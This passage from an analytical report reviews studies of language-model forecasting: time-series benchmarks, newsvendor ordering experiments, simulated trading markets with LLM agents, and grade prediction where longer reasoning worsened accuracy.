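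The score was mean squared error, averaged over three runs. A method wins a comparison if its error is lower than that of the same company's ordinary model answering directly, and ties count as losses. The table shows each method's total wins across all eight series and four settings.

| Method | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 10 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 46% |
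| Self-correction | 12 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 48% |
| Self-consistency | 21 of 32 | 21 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 65% |
| Reasoning model | 5 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 32% |

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step made little difference overall, and two of the three reasoning models usually forecast worse than their ordinary counterparts. Liu and colleagues report an "average effectiveness" of 66.67% for the three prompting methods and 33.33% for reasoning models. The percentages calculated from their win counts are 53% and 32%, so the prompting methods' advantage is smaller than reported. Almost all of it comes from self-consistency, one of the three methods.

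The DeepSeek pair is the cleanest comparison, because DeepSeek trained both models from the same base model. The reasoning model won slightly more often, 18 times in 32. OpenAI sold o1-mini as a small, cheap model, so its poor results against GPT-4o may be due as much to its size as to reasoning.

All of these counts are based on very little data. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, the researchers scored only forecasts for dates after October 2023, and their series end in April 2024. That leaves about six values for each monthly series. The 96 comparisons behind each percentage reuse the same eight stretches of history, so they are far from independent. The answers may still be in the training data of the Google and DeepSeek models, which were released more than a year after October 2023.

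Liu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps more when the model has text to read alongside the numbers. Self-correction had noticeably more wins with text (27 of 48) than without it (19), but self-consistency had nearly the same number (32 with text and 30 without).

### Why combining answers works

Self-consistency, the most successful reasoning strategy in the benchmark, doesn't ask the model to reason. Liu and colleagues' published code sends the basic prompt three times, without the step-by-step instruction, and averages the forecasts, although the paper's text says it takes the median. Averaging is a simpler explanation for the strategy's success than the one they suggest, which is that it picks the most coherent of several lines of reasoning.

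Averaging reduces squared error whatever produced the answers. Suppose a model's answers to one question have an average of a and a variance of v, and the outcome is y. The expected squared errors are

one answer: (a − y)² + v

mean of K answers: (a − y)² + v/K

If the outcome is 100 and the answers scatter around 104 with a standard deviation of 12, a single answer has an expected squared error of 16 + 144 = 160. The mean of three answers has 16 + 48 = 64, and the mean of 32 has about 20, but averaging more answers cannot bring the error below 16.

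Averaging a model's repeated forecasts does not remove the error caused by a heuristic shortcut. For the series at the start of this report, which jumps from 100 to 140, a model that always averages the whole list will answer 110 each time, so the mean of a hundred answers is still 110.

Liu and colleagues' own work provides good evidence for the arithmetic explanation. They ran a similar test on Chronos and Moirai, two forecasting networks that write no reasoning. They drew between 1 and 160 possible futures from each network and took the median as the forecast. The table gives the squared error of Chronos on hourly electricity use, in thousands. The bottom row is calculated from the formula above, fitted only to the first two figures.

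| Samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 101.2 | 63.7 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Formula | 101.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 54.6 |

The formula fits closely, even though it is for a mean and the researchers used a median. They call the pattern a "test-time scaling law", but on this series, averaging out random scatter accounts for most of it.

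The choice between mean and median matters when an answer is wildly wrong, because one extreme answer among three can greatly shift the mean but not the median. DeepSeek-V3's error on travel volume was 0.414 with one direct answer and 94.3 with self-consistency. GPT-4o's error on gasoline prices rose similarly, from 0.365 to 33.7. These two results also suggest that the software used the mean.

### The same error from different companies' models

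Several scores are identical to three decimal places across models from different companies, and their spread over three runs is only 0.001, the smallest the paper reports. This unusual agreement bears directly on whether models use fixed rules.

| Series | Months ahead | Error | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel volume | 3 | 0.201 | Gemini Thinking, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Travel volume | 6 | 0.414 | Gemini Thinking, DeepSeek-V3 |
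| Trade balance | 3 | 0.583 | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Trade balance | 6 | 0.359 | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Disaster grants | 3 | 0.259 | Gemini Thinking, GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt |
| Disaster grants | 6 | 0.207 | Gemini Thinking, o1-mini |

On chicken prices three months ahead, DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.712 in the tests with text, again with almost no spread. GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt averaged 0.909 without text, with a standard deviation of 1.275. Three runs would have that average and spread if one scored 2.712 and the other two about 0.007, so one GPT-4o run may have matched DeepSeek-R1's score.

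Two different forecasts can have the same error by chance, but this many matches must come from the same forecast. At least for unemployment, that forecast can't be the last value. Unemployment usually changes little in three months, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's direct forecasts had an error of 0.002, whereas Gemini Thinking's error was 0.311 in every run. An average over a long stretch of the series would fit better, since it can be far from the current level.

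This figure seems more likely to be a default value from the benchmark's software than a mean the models calculated. The software looks for each forecast between two markers in the model's answer, and it may have filled in the default when it found no usable forecast there. It would be surprising for a language model to add up 96 numbers in text and get the same figure every time, and even more surprising for models from three companies to do so.

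Either way, these scores don't measure how well a model reasoned about the data. Fifteen of Gemini Thinking's 32 comparisons involve such scores. It wins 5 of the other 17, so its record is still poor without them. Two of o1-mini's five wins also involve such scores. Both are on the trade balance, where a fixed answer beat GPT-4o's own forecasts.

### What changed in the revised version

The first version credited DeepSeek-R1's better result to its training method, group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Liu and colleagues argued that rewarding outcomes suits forecasting because nobody can say in advance what the right chain of reasoning is. They contrasted this approach with the one they believed OpenAI had used for o1-mini, although OpenAI has not published the details.

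The comparison included one successful model and two unsuccessful ones, each from a different company, so it couldn't support the training explanation. The version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also titled *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, still ranks DeepSeek-R1 first among the reasoning models but acknowledges that differences in model family and training data confound that explanation. It also replaces the term "scaling law" with "trend". Self-consistency remains the best of the prompting methods.

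The revision also adds a finding about hybrid models, which can answer directly or reason first, with an adjustable amount of effort. Low to moderate effort often gave the best "win-rate trade-off". The trade-off presumably weighs accuracy against cost, so the finding suggests that extra reasoning soon improves forecasts too little to justify its cost, though not necessarily that it makes them worse. This agrees with the measles test, where extended thinking barely changed the long-range forecasts of three models.

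This is plausible for a list of 96 numbers. Once a model has found the seasonal pattern and the trend, it has no more information to use, and if it keeps reasoning it may find patterns in noise. Varying the effort setting is also a better test than comparing long traces with short ones, because a model may write more when a series is hard to forecast.

### Simple rules as competitors

REC4TS compares language models with one another. A model could win every comparison and still forecast worse than a rule that fits in one line of a spreadsheet. For series with a season, the usual rule is the seasonal repeat, which copies the value from the same point in the previous cycle:

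ŷₙ₊ₕ = yₙ₊ₕ₋ₛ

Here s is the length of the cycle, such as 12 for monthly data, and h is at most s. Linear models also take little compute. Some can be trained on the input sequence alone, and these have been more accurate than prompted language models while using less compute. Noise accounts for much of the language models' disadvantage. A linear fit averages noise over many values, while a model continuing a string of digits may reproduce a random fluctuation as if it were a pattern.

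Those results don't settle how current reasoning models would do. A reasoning model can compute a linear fit or a seasonal repeat in its reasoning trace, and can do so exactly with a programming tool. On a stable series, it could then match the simple rule's accuracy by applying the rule itself. To do better than the rule, it would have to recognise when the rule doesn't apply.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that doubts about language models in forecasting come from narrow tests and disappear at scale. Their study uses 8 billion observations and 17 forecasting scenarios to compare strategies for aligning language models with time series, both inside and outside their training domains. Because it studies models aligned this way, it is weak evidence about an unmodified model that receives a list of numbers in a prompt.

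### Scoring the reasoning itself

*TFRBench*, by Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning trace as well as its forecast error, because a low error doesn't show how the model reached its forecast. It has ten datasets from five domains, with hourly to monthly data. Its conference summary lists electricity demand, traffic, product sales, cloud workload and stock prices as typical uses of forecasting.

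Nobody knows the one correct explanation of a forecast, so the researchers first had to produce something to compare a trace with. They used five AI agents, responsible for searching, reasoning, forecasting, verification and summary, which drafted an explanation, checked it and refined it. A language model acting as judge then compared each tested model's trace with this reference and gave it four marks from 1 to 5:

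- **Domain relevance:** whether the trace uses the field's terms and logic correctly.
- **Forecasting correctness:** whether it identifies the trend, the season and the turning points.
- **Event relevance:** whether it links real events, such as a holiday, to movements in the data.
- **Logic-to-number consistency:** whether the forecast matches the description in the trace.

Most models did well on consistency but poorly on forecasting correctness, and most were also weak on events. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias". The models' numbers fitted their descriptions of the future, but the descriptions were wrong. The mistake therefore came before the models produced the numbers, in how they processed the series or what they predicted would happen next.

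A trace can score high on consistency and still use a heuristic shortcut. For the series that jumps to 140, a trace that reads "the average is 110, so the forecast is 110" should get full marks for consistency. It should lose marks for forecasting correctness, provided that the reference explanation mentions the jump. A high consistency score also doesn't show that the trace caused the forecast.

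Ahamed and colleagues found that information about weather and holidays improved forecasts for energy and transport, where both affect demand, but worsened forecasts for web and cloud computing data. A model that has read about an event may predict an effect on a server's workload even when there is none. They measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a naive rule on past data. The rule usually repeats the last value or the value from the same point in the previous season.

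Language models also forecast considerably better when the researchers put the reference explanations in the prompt than when the models predicted the numbers directly. Ahamed and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning drives accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on what the verification agent compared the drafts with. If the agents refined an explanation until it led to the actual outcome, the explanation reflects knowledge of that outcome, and any forecaster would benefit from reading it. A fairer comparison would use explanations written without access to the outcome.

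### Counting the rules behind the forecasts

None of these scores shows how often a model just averages past values, repeats the last one, extends a straight line or copies last year's values. No one seems to have published a count of this for each model. Without such counts, any claim that one model relies on these shortcuts more than another rests on selected examples.

Liu and colleagues released Time-Thinking, a collection of forecasts from their six models, with reasoning traces where available. It contains much of the material needed to count how often the models' forecasts match each of the four rules. For each input, a researcher could calculate the rules' forecasts and check which, if any, match the model's.

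The series would have to be ones on which the rules disagree. Suppose a shop sells 100 lamps in every month except December, when it sells 160, and the model sees eight full years. The forecasts for the following year are:

| Month | Mean of all | Last value | Fitted line | Seasonal repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105 | 160 | 107 | 100 |
| December | 105 | 160 | 107 | 160 |

A December forecast of 160 matches both repeating the last value and repeating the seasonal pattern, so the researcher also needs the January forecast to tell the two methods apart. The mean and the fitted line give such similar forecasts that a little rounding would hide the difference.

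The trace could then show whether the model checked the data before it chose a rule. In one trace, the model might compare all eight Decembers, find the same peak in each and only then copy last year's numbers. In another, it might start with "monthly data, so repeat last year" and produce the same forecast. To test whether the comparison affected the forecast, the researcher could lower the most recent December to 100, as if the shop had closed for the month. Repeating last year's numbers would then predict 100 for the next December. Because the other seven Decembers still have a peak, a model that uses all eight years should forecast well above 100 unless it has reason to think the peak won't return.

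Such a count would also need the models' original answers. If the software inserted default values into REC4TS, a researcher working only from the final numbers could mistake a formatting failure for a model predicting the average.

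## Ordering stock and trading assets

The best order for a shopkeeper who expects to sell 150 units depends on costs as well as the forecast, so a model can read the data correctly and still order badly. Markets add another difficulty because participants' forecasts help set the prices they are trying to predict.

### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and a customer who finds none left is a lost sale. If each copy costs c and sells for p, an order of q and a demand of d give

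profit = p × min(q, d) − c × q

The best order is the value of q for which

P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c) / p

Suppose a unit sells for 12 and costs 3, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The formula gives 9/12 = 0.75, so the best order is about 225. At that point the next unit has about a 1-in-4 chance of selling, so it brings in about 3 on average, which is what it costs. If a unit costs 9, it needs a 3-in-4 chance of selling to cover its cost, and the best order falls to about 75. Average demand is 150 in both cases, but ordering 150 earns less than the best order. It earns an average of about 900 a round instead of 1,010 when a unit costs 3, and nothing instead of about 110 when a unit costs 9.

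Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the three is a reasoning model, though they were prompted to explain each order. Each model received the price, the cost and the range of demand, and after each of 15 rounds it received the actual demand and its profit. The table compares the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000.

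| | Unit cost 3 | Unit cost 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 148 | 158 | −11 |

Tripling the cost should cut the order by 150 units. The two GPT models cut theirs by only 7, and the Llama model increased its order. Liu and colleagues describe this as a pull towards average demand, which fits the Llama model well. The GPT models ordered 20 to 30 units more than average demand at both costs, so they seem instead to order a roughly fixed amount. Ordering 175 units at a cost of 9 loses about 90 a round on average.

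In a second experiment, the researchers put the formula in the prompt, and GPT-4o applied it almost exactly. GPT-4 sometimes calculated an answer and then chose a different one. In one explanation, it wrote that the formula suggested 225 but it would order 210 "to mitigate surplus risk". The paper places this example in the condition with a cost of 9, where the formula gives 75, so either GPT-4 used the wrong cost or the paper mislabelled the example.

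A third experiment still supplied the formula but moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that no order in that range could lose money. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980 on average, close to the best orders of 1,125 and 975, while the Llama model ordered about 1,000 at both costs. The paper concludes that the biases come from the models' architecture rather than from gaps in their knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, because supplying the formula removed most of the bias in two of the three models.

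### Leaning on the average while chasing the last value

Demand in each round was independent of the round before, and the models knew its range, so they had no reason to adjust their orders after seeing the latest demand. When people move their orders towards the last demand anyway, researchers call it demand chasing.

Liu and colleagues grouped the rounds by how far the previous order had missed demand, then counted how often the next order moved towards that demand. The ranges below cover games that started with either the low or the high cost.

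| | After the largest quarter of misses | After the smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86–93% | 71–72% |
| GPT-4o | 83–100% | 11–83% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69–75% | 38–42% |
| People | 17–38% | 23–25% |

Orders that varied at random would also move towards the last demand slightly more than half the time, because an unusually low order makes both a shortage and a larger next order more likely. That can't explain figures near 90%. People usually left their order unchanged, even when it had been far from demand.

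So the same models leaned on a long-run level and overreacted to the last value. Exponential smoothing can produce both patterns. Applied to orders, it moves each order a fixed share α of the way towards the last demand. With α = 0.3, an order of 150 followed by a demand of 270 becomes 186. Every change is a step towards the latest demand, yet over many rounds the average order settles at average demand, whatever the unit costs. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model relies too much on the mean or that it overreacts to noise, depending on whether they look only at the average order or only at the changes.

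The rule doesn't fit every order. It would never move an order away from the last demand, but GPT-4o did so after 83% of small misses in one condition. The models' explanations suggest a looser mix of reasons. GPT-4 described small differences as new trends. After a round of high demand, GPT-4o once ordered 230 when the best order was 75, and its stated reason was to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization".

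### When demand shifts partway

A real shop doesn't know the range of demand and has to estimate it from past sales, so the latest figures do carry information. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on this version of the problem, in which unsold stock carries over to the next period at a holding cost. The models received five past demand figures and then placed orders for 50 periods. In some of the simulated series, average demand changed permanently in period 16, for example from 100 to 200 or from 100 to 50.

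The researchers compared the models with a standard stock rule that estimates demand from the average of all past values. When the profit on a unit equals the cost of holding it for a period, and deliveries are immediate, the rule orders enough to bring stock up to that average. If demand jumped from 100 to 200 in period 16, the rule's target would still be only about 163 in period 50.

The score in the table is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it served every customer and never held leftovers. Each figure is an average over eight series with equal costs and immediate delivery. In the middle rows, the model estimated demand and the rule placed the order. The bottom row is a calculation for a shop that knows the true average in every period.

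| | Stable demand | Rise in period 16 | Fall in period 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.778 | 0.710 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash orders | 0.619 | 0.760 | 0.542 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast orders | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.610 |
| GPT-5 Mini orders | 0.751 | 0.816 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3 Flash estimates, rule orders | 0.765 | 0.818 | 0.709 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast estimates, rule orders | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| GPT-5 Mini estimates, rule orders | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.663 |
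| True average known | 0.778 | 0.856 | 0.765 |

After a rise in demand, the models' estimates recovered between two-thirds and three-quarters of the score that the standard rule had lost, and they barely lowered the score when demand was stable. Each period of ordering at the old level lowers the score by about 0.009, so the remaining shortfall equals four to six such periods, the first of which was unavoidable. Ordinary estimation error accounts for some of the rest, so the models probably adjusted within a few periods. In one example from Baek and colleagues, the model flagged the shift in period 17, after one figure from the new level, and treated it as confirmed in period 18.

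The models also reacted to noise. In a stable series with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, Gemini 3 Flash was given demands of 122, 121 and 145. It recorded a "demand regime shift" and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five values were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. A value of 145 or more occurs by chance about once in 28 periods, so a 50-period series should contain one or two. By contrast, a jump from 100 to 200 is four standard deviations, so a single value is good evidence of it. These false alarms have the same drawback as a low discount factor.

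Gemini's weak results when it placed its own orders came more from how it handled costs than from its forecasts. When running out cost the same as holding a unit, it should have had stock left over in about half of all periods, but across all the delivery settings it had some left in 74%. When running out became 19 times as costly as holding a unit, that share rose only to 76%, while the standard rule's share rose from 47% to 60%. At least some newer models evidently still respond weakly to costs, as the older models did in the newsvendor problem. Slow deliveries made Gemini's results worse. When orders took four periods to arrive, it scored 0.015 on stable demand, compared with 0.519 for the rule.

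The models got these good results with a prompt that asked them to keep notes on sustained shifts in demand, so the experiment shows only that they can find a shift when told to look for one.

### Markets that run on forecasts

Unlike a shop's forecast of how many customers will come, a forecast in a financial market can change the outcome, because people who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. Economists study this in laboratory markets where participants only forecast the price, and a formula turns their forecasts into the actual price.

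del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into two such markets, each with six participants and 50 rounds:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The first formula has positive feedback, as in a market for shares. If the average forecast is 80, the price is about 79, so the forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. The second has negative feedback, as in a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and bring the price down. With this formula, an average forecast of 80 produces a price of about 41. If everyone forecasts 60, the price stays at 60 in both markets, apart from noise.

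Earlier experiments had found that one equation describes most people's forecasts:

forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × last price change

Different values give familiar rules. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 74 and the participant's own last forecast was 68.

| Heuristic | Values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: repeat the last price | α₁ = 1 | 74 |
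| Adaptive: move partway to the last price | α₁ = α₂ = 0.5 | 71 |
| Trend-following: add the last change | α₁ = 1, β = 1 | 78 |
| Fundamentalist: expect the underlying value | all zero | 60 |

The naive rule is the last-value forecast, and the adaptive rule is exponential smoothing. People use different rules in different markets, with an average β of 0.67 in the positive-feedback market and 0 in the negative-feedback market.

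With three of their own earlier answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed trends under positive feedback and hardly at all under negative feedback, as people did. GPT-4's β was close to the human figure, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people. Under negative feedback, people reached the stable price within about 10 rounds, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25. The models' strategies also varied less between participants than people's did.

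This may be less impressive than it looks, because the prompt told the models which kind of market they were in. They could have chosen a rule from that description without using the prices. Their written reasons don't help much in determining whether they did. At the top of one bubble, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that it predicted a further rise, then gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how the model samples its answers.

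### Frontier models among trend-followers

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a harder market with 15 models. Participants forecast two periods ahead, and the price depends on what they expect next:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, which gives the asset an underlying value of 3/0.05 = 60. The models received the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation. They earned up to 1,300 points a round for accuracy and nothing if they were off by 7 or more. Forecasts were capped at 1,000, but the models were told this only if they tried to go higher.

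When all six agents ran on the same model, Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to 60. Seven other models made biased forecasts but avoided bubbles, in which the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs. Groups of people had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

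All five models that formed bubbles reason before answering. To test whether this mattered, the researchers switched reasoning off in Qwen3-14B. The model formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it. When they left reasoning off but told the model to look for curved or exponential trends, it formed bubbles in 52% of runs. Written reasoning seems to have led this model to extrapolate in more elaborate ways, but not to do the simple division that gives 60. The model was still not a good forecaster without reasoning, since 90% of those agents were biased.

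If everyone in a market forecasts 60, the price is always 60, and we can't tell whether Gemini-3-Flash is reading the prices because a program that always printed 60 would get the same result. To test this, Saxena and colleagues changed the prices by placing a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend after earning little.

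The switch to following the trend was reasonable, because the task was to forecast the price, and with five trend-followers in the market the price did have a trend. One participant can barely move the price. If five participants forecast 120 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 108, compared with about 117 if all six forecast 120. A participant who keeps forecasting 60 while prices stay above 100 earns nothing. GPT-4o's extrapolation of weekly stock returns was an error because those returns tend to reverse slightly. In this market the last price change was informative, and the models began using it only after the trend had appeared in the prices.

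Extending the trend stops being sound when the trend is about to end. A bubble under a cap of 1,000 has to stop growing, so a participant who extends the trend all the way to the crash is using a shortcut again. Gemini-3-Flash seems to have handled this better by trying to work out what the other agents would forecast. It earned 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in the same markets. GPT-5 Mini moved its forecasts gradually from 60 towards the trend and earned 320, while the Qwen agents in its markets earned 406. Switching rules was reasonable, but both models earned far less than 1,300, so neither predicted the other agents well.

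Gemini sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its prompt, and it could identify the 2008 experiment on which the market was based. Some of its success may therefore also come from knowing how such markets work.

Gemini's trading helped its earnings but not the market's stability. With six Qwen agents, a bubble took 6.6 periods to peak and then 8.6 to lose half its height. Replacing one Qwen agent with Gemini shortened these times to 6.1 and 5.9 periods, while replacing one with GPT-5 Mini lengthened both to 9.2. In a market that mixed six different models, about half of 50 runs produced a bubble, some after a long calm, although only two of the models formed bubbles on their own.

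### When the true value jumps

In those markets the underlying value never changed. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated an asset whose true value rises from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and falls to 90 after two-thirds. The agents trade instead of forecasting, and the price moves with their net orders:

new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders

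The researchers measured how many units each model ordered per unit of the gap between true value and price, a slope they call λ. If every trader orders λ times the gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. The last column gives this factor for a δ of 0.2, chosen for illustration.

| Model | λ | Average distance of price from true value | A gap of 20 after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 3.3 |
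| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 5.4 |

Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest general benchmark scores, closed the gap most slowly, and the model with the lowest scores closed it fastest, but three models are too few to show a trend. Larger orders are better only up to a point, since the price overshoots once δλ passes 1. The agents also received a noisy estimate of the true value every round and didn't have to infer the jump from prices, so the experiment measures how strongly they acted on a signal, which is only part of responsiveness.

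The risk comes from what the agents have in common. After subtracting the part of each order that the gap explains, the researchers looked at what was left. If these remainders have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of r between agents, then for N agents

variance of the average remainder = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor on the variance. In a separate test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, a single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, so even a very large group of such models would remove only about half of the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so aren't independent.

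Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, with a false claim that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower one. A trader who accepts this values an asset worth 120 at about 92 to 96, and so sells at 100 when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of language models, the price ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Some of this effect is simply obedience to the instruction.

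## Predicting grades when some features mislead

Predicting a student's grade means weighing several quantities, such as hours of study and hours of sleep, whereas the values in a time series all measure the same one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models this task and found that several predicted less accurately as their reasoning traces got longer.

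### Five kinds of hours and a stress level

The records come from a public survey of students' lifestyles. Each lists a student's ID number, gender, stress level (low, moderate or high) and daily hours of study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities. A model has to use these to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested nine models from 2025 on 500 students. The prompt contained either the student's record alone or the record plus 8 or 16 worked examples, which were other students' records with their grades.

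The researchers varied the length of the traces in two ways. First, they set a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt, from 0 to 16,384 for Claude models, and told the model it had to use all of it. They ran OpenAI's models at their low, medium and high settings instead, because users can't switch off those models' reasoning. Second, they left the budget out of the prompt, drew five answers per student and ranked them by length.

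### From study hours to sleep

Study hours predict these students' grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, while sleep is almost unrelated to grades, at −0.10. Without worked examples, the prompt contains no grades, so a model can't learn this from it. It has to rely on a prior, meaning what it already assumes about students.

One of the students studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. The real grade was 7.3, and Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it went through every feature and described the study time as significant, but then focused on the short sleep and heavy exercise and predicted 6.7. With 16,384 tokens, it covered the same features and predicted 5.

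Both traces added up the five kinds of hours and got exactly 24, but did nothing more with the total, which could have been a clue to what "physical activity" means. Other records printed in the paper also add up to 24, so the category may include whatever time the others leave, and this student was not necessarily an exhausted athlete.

The table shows how closely Opus 4's predictions followed each feature across all the students. The "ideal" column is calculated as r/R, which is the correlation between the best linear forecast and each feature. Here r is the feature's correlation with real grades, and R is the forecast's correlation with real grades. The calculation uses R = 0.73, which is correct if the other features don't improve the forecast beyond what study hours provide.

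| Correlation with | Real grades | Ideal forecast | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 16 examples, no reasoning | 16 examples, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Stress level | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
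| Sleep | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Real grades | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Without examples, the correlation with study hours fell by half as the reasoning budget grew, and the correlation with sleep nearly doubled. Most of the change came with the first 1,024 tokens, so turning reasoning on had more effect than extending it.

Gema and colleagues describe sleep, activity and stress as plausible but incorrect features. That description fits sleep, but the predictions' correlation with activity was close to ideal, and stress is the second-best predictor. Students under more stress had higher grades, presumably because they studied more. Opus 4 with reasoning used this informative feature in the wrong direction, predicting lower grades for more stressed students.

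Ranking the students by study hours alone gives a correlation of 0.73 with real grades, compared with 0.30 for Opus 4 without reasoning and 0.64 with examples.

### The other eight models

Each pair of figures below gives the result without examples at the shortest reasoning setting, then at the longest. The shortest setting is "low" for OpenAI's models and no reasoning for the rest. The last column shows how the error changed with the assigned budget.

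| Model | Correlation with real grades | With study hours | With sleep | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.30 to 0.14 | 0.43 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.57 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.20 to −0.02 | 0.30 to 0.02 | 0.44 to 0.69 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.02 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.00 | 0.53 to 0.61 | No clear trend |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06 to −0.16 | 0.10 to −0.19 | 0.62 to 0.63 | Rose |
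| QwQ-32B | 0.19 to −0.19 | 0.26 to −0.23 | 0.53 to 0.66 | No clear trend |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.43 to −0.17 | −0.55 to −0.18 | 0.45 to 0.62 | Fell |
| o3-mini | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.62 to 0.66 | Rose |
| o4-mini | 0.11 to 0.10 | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.57 to 0.56 | No clear trend |
| o3 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.66 to 0.61 | No clear trend |

Gema and colleagues explain the finding as a shift from a reasonable prior, that study matters most, to relying on less predictive features. Only Opus 4 really fits that description, because every other model's predictions already followed sleep more closely than study at the shortest reasoning setting. Qwen3-32B improved with reasoning. Without it, the model predicted such low grades for students with high stress (a correlation of −0.87) that its predictions were negatively correlated with the real grades.

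The paper plots the errors at each length but doesn't list their values. For the Claude and OpenAI models, the charts cover roughly 0.5 to 0.9 grade points. The researchers call the measure root mean square error, but they took the square root for each student before averaging, which makes it the average absolute error. They counted a change as a rise or fall only if it exceeded 0.05 and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

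The correlations don't fully explain the errors. The error of o3-mini rose although its correlations with study hours and real grades improved slightly, while QwQ-32B's correlations collapsed without a clear trend in its error. A standard formula for squared error shows how this can happen:

average squared error = (p̄ − ȳ)² + (sₚ − r·sᵧ)² + (1 − r²)·sᵧ²

Here p̄ and ȳ are the means of the predicted and real grades, sₚ and sᵧ are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. The first term measures whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and it does not depend on r. A model that takes two points off every grade for lack of rest has a large error even if it ranks the students perfectly. Some of the growth in error may therefore come from generally lower predictions, such as the one that fell from 7.2 to 5.

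### Is the length to blame?

A reader of the forum post *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that confusion might cause both the long traces and the errors. If a model writes more and answers worse when it gets stuck on a record, long traces would be linked to more errors even if length did no harm.

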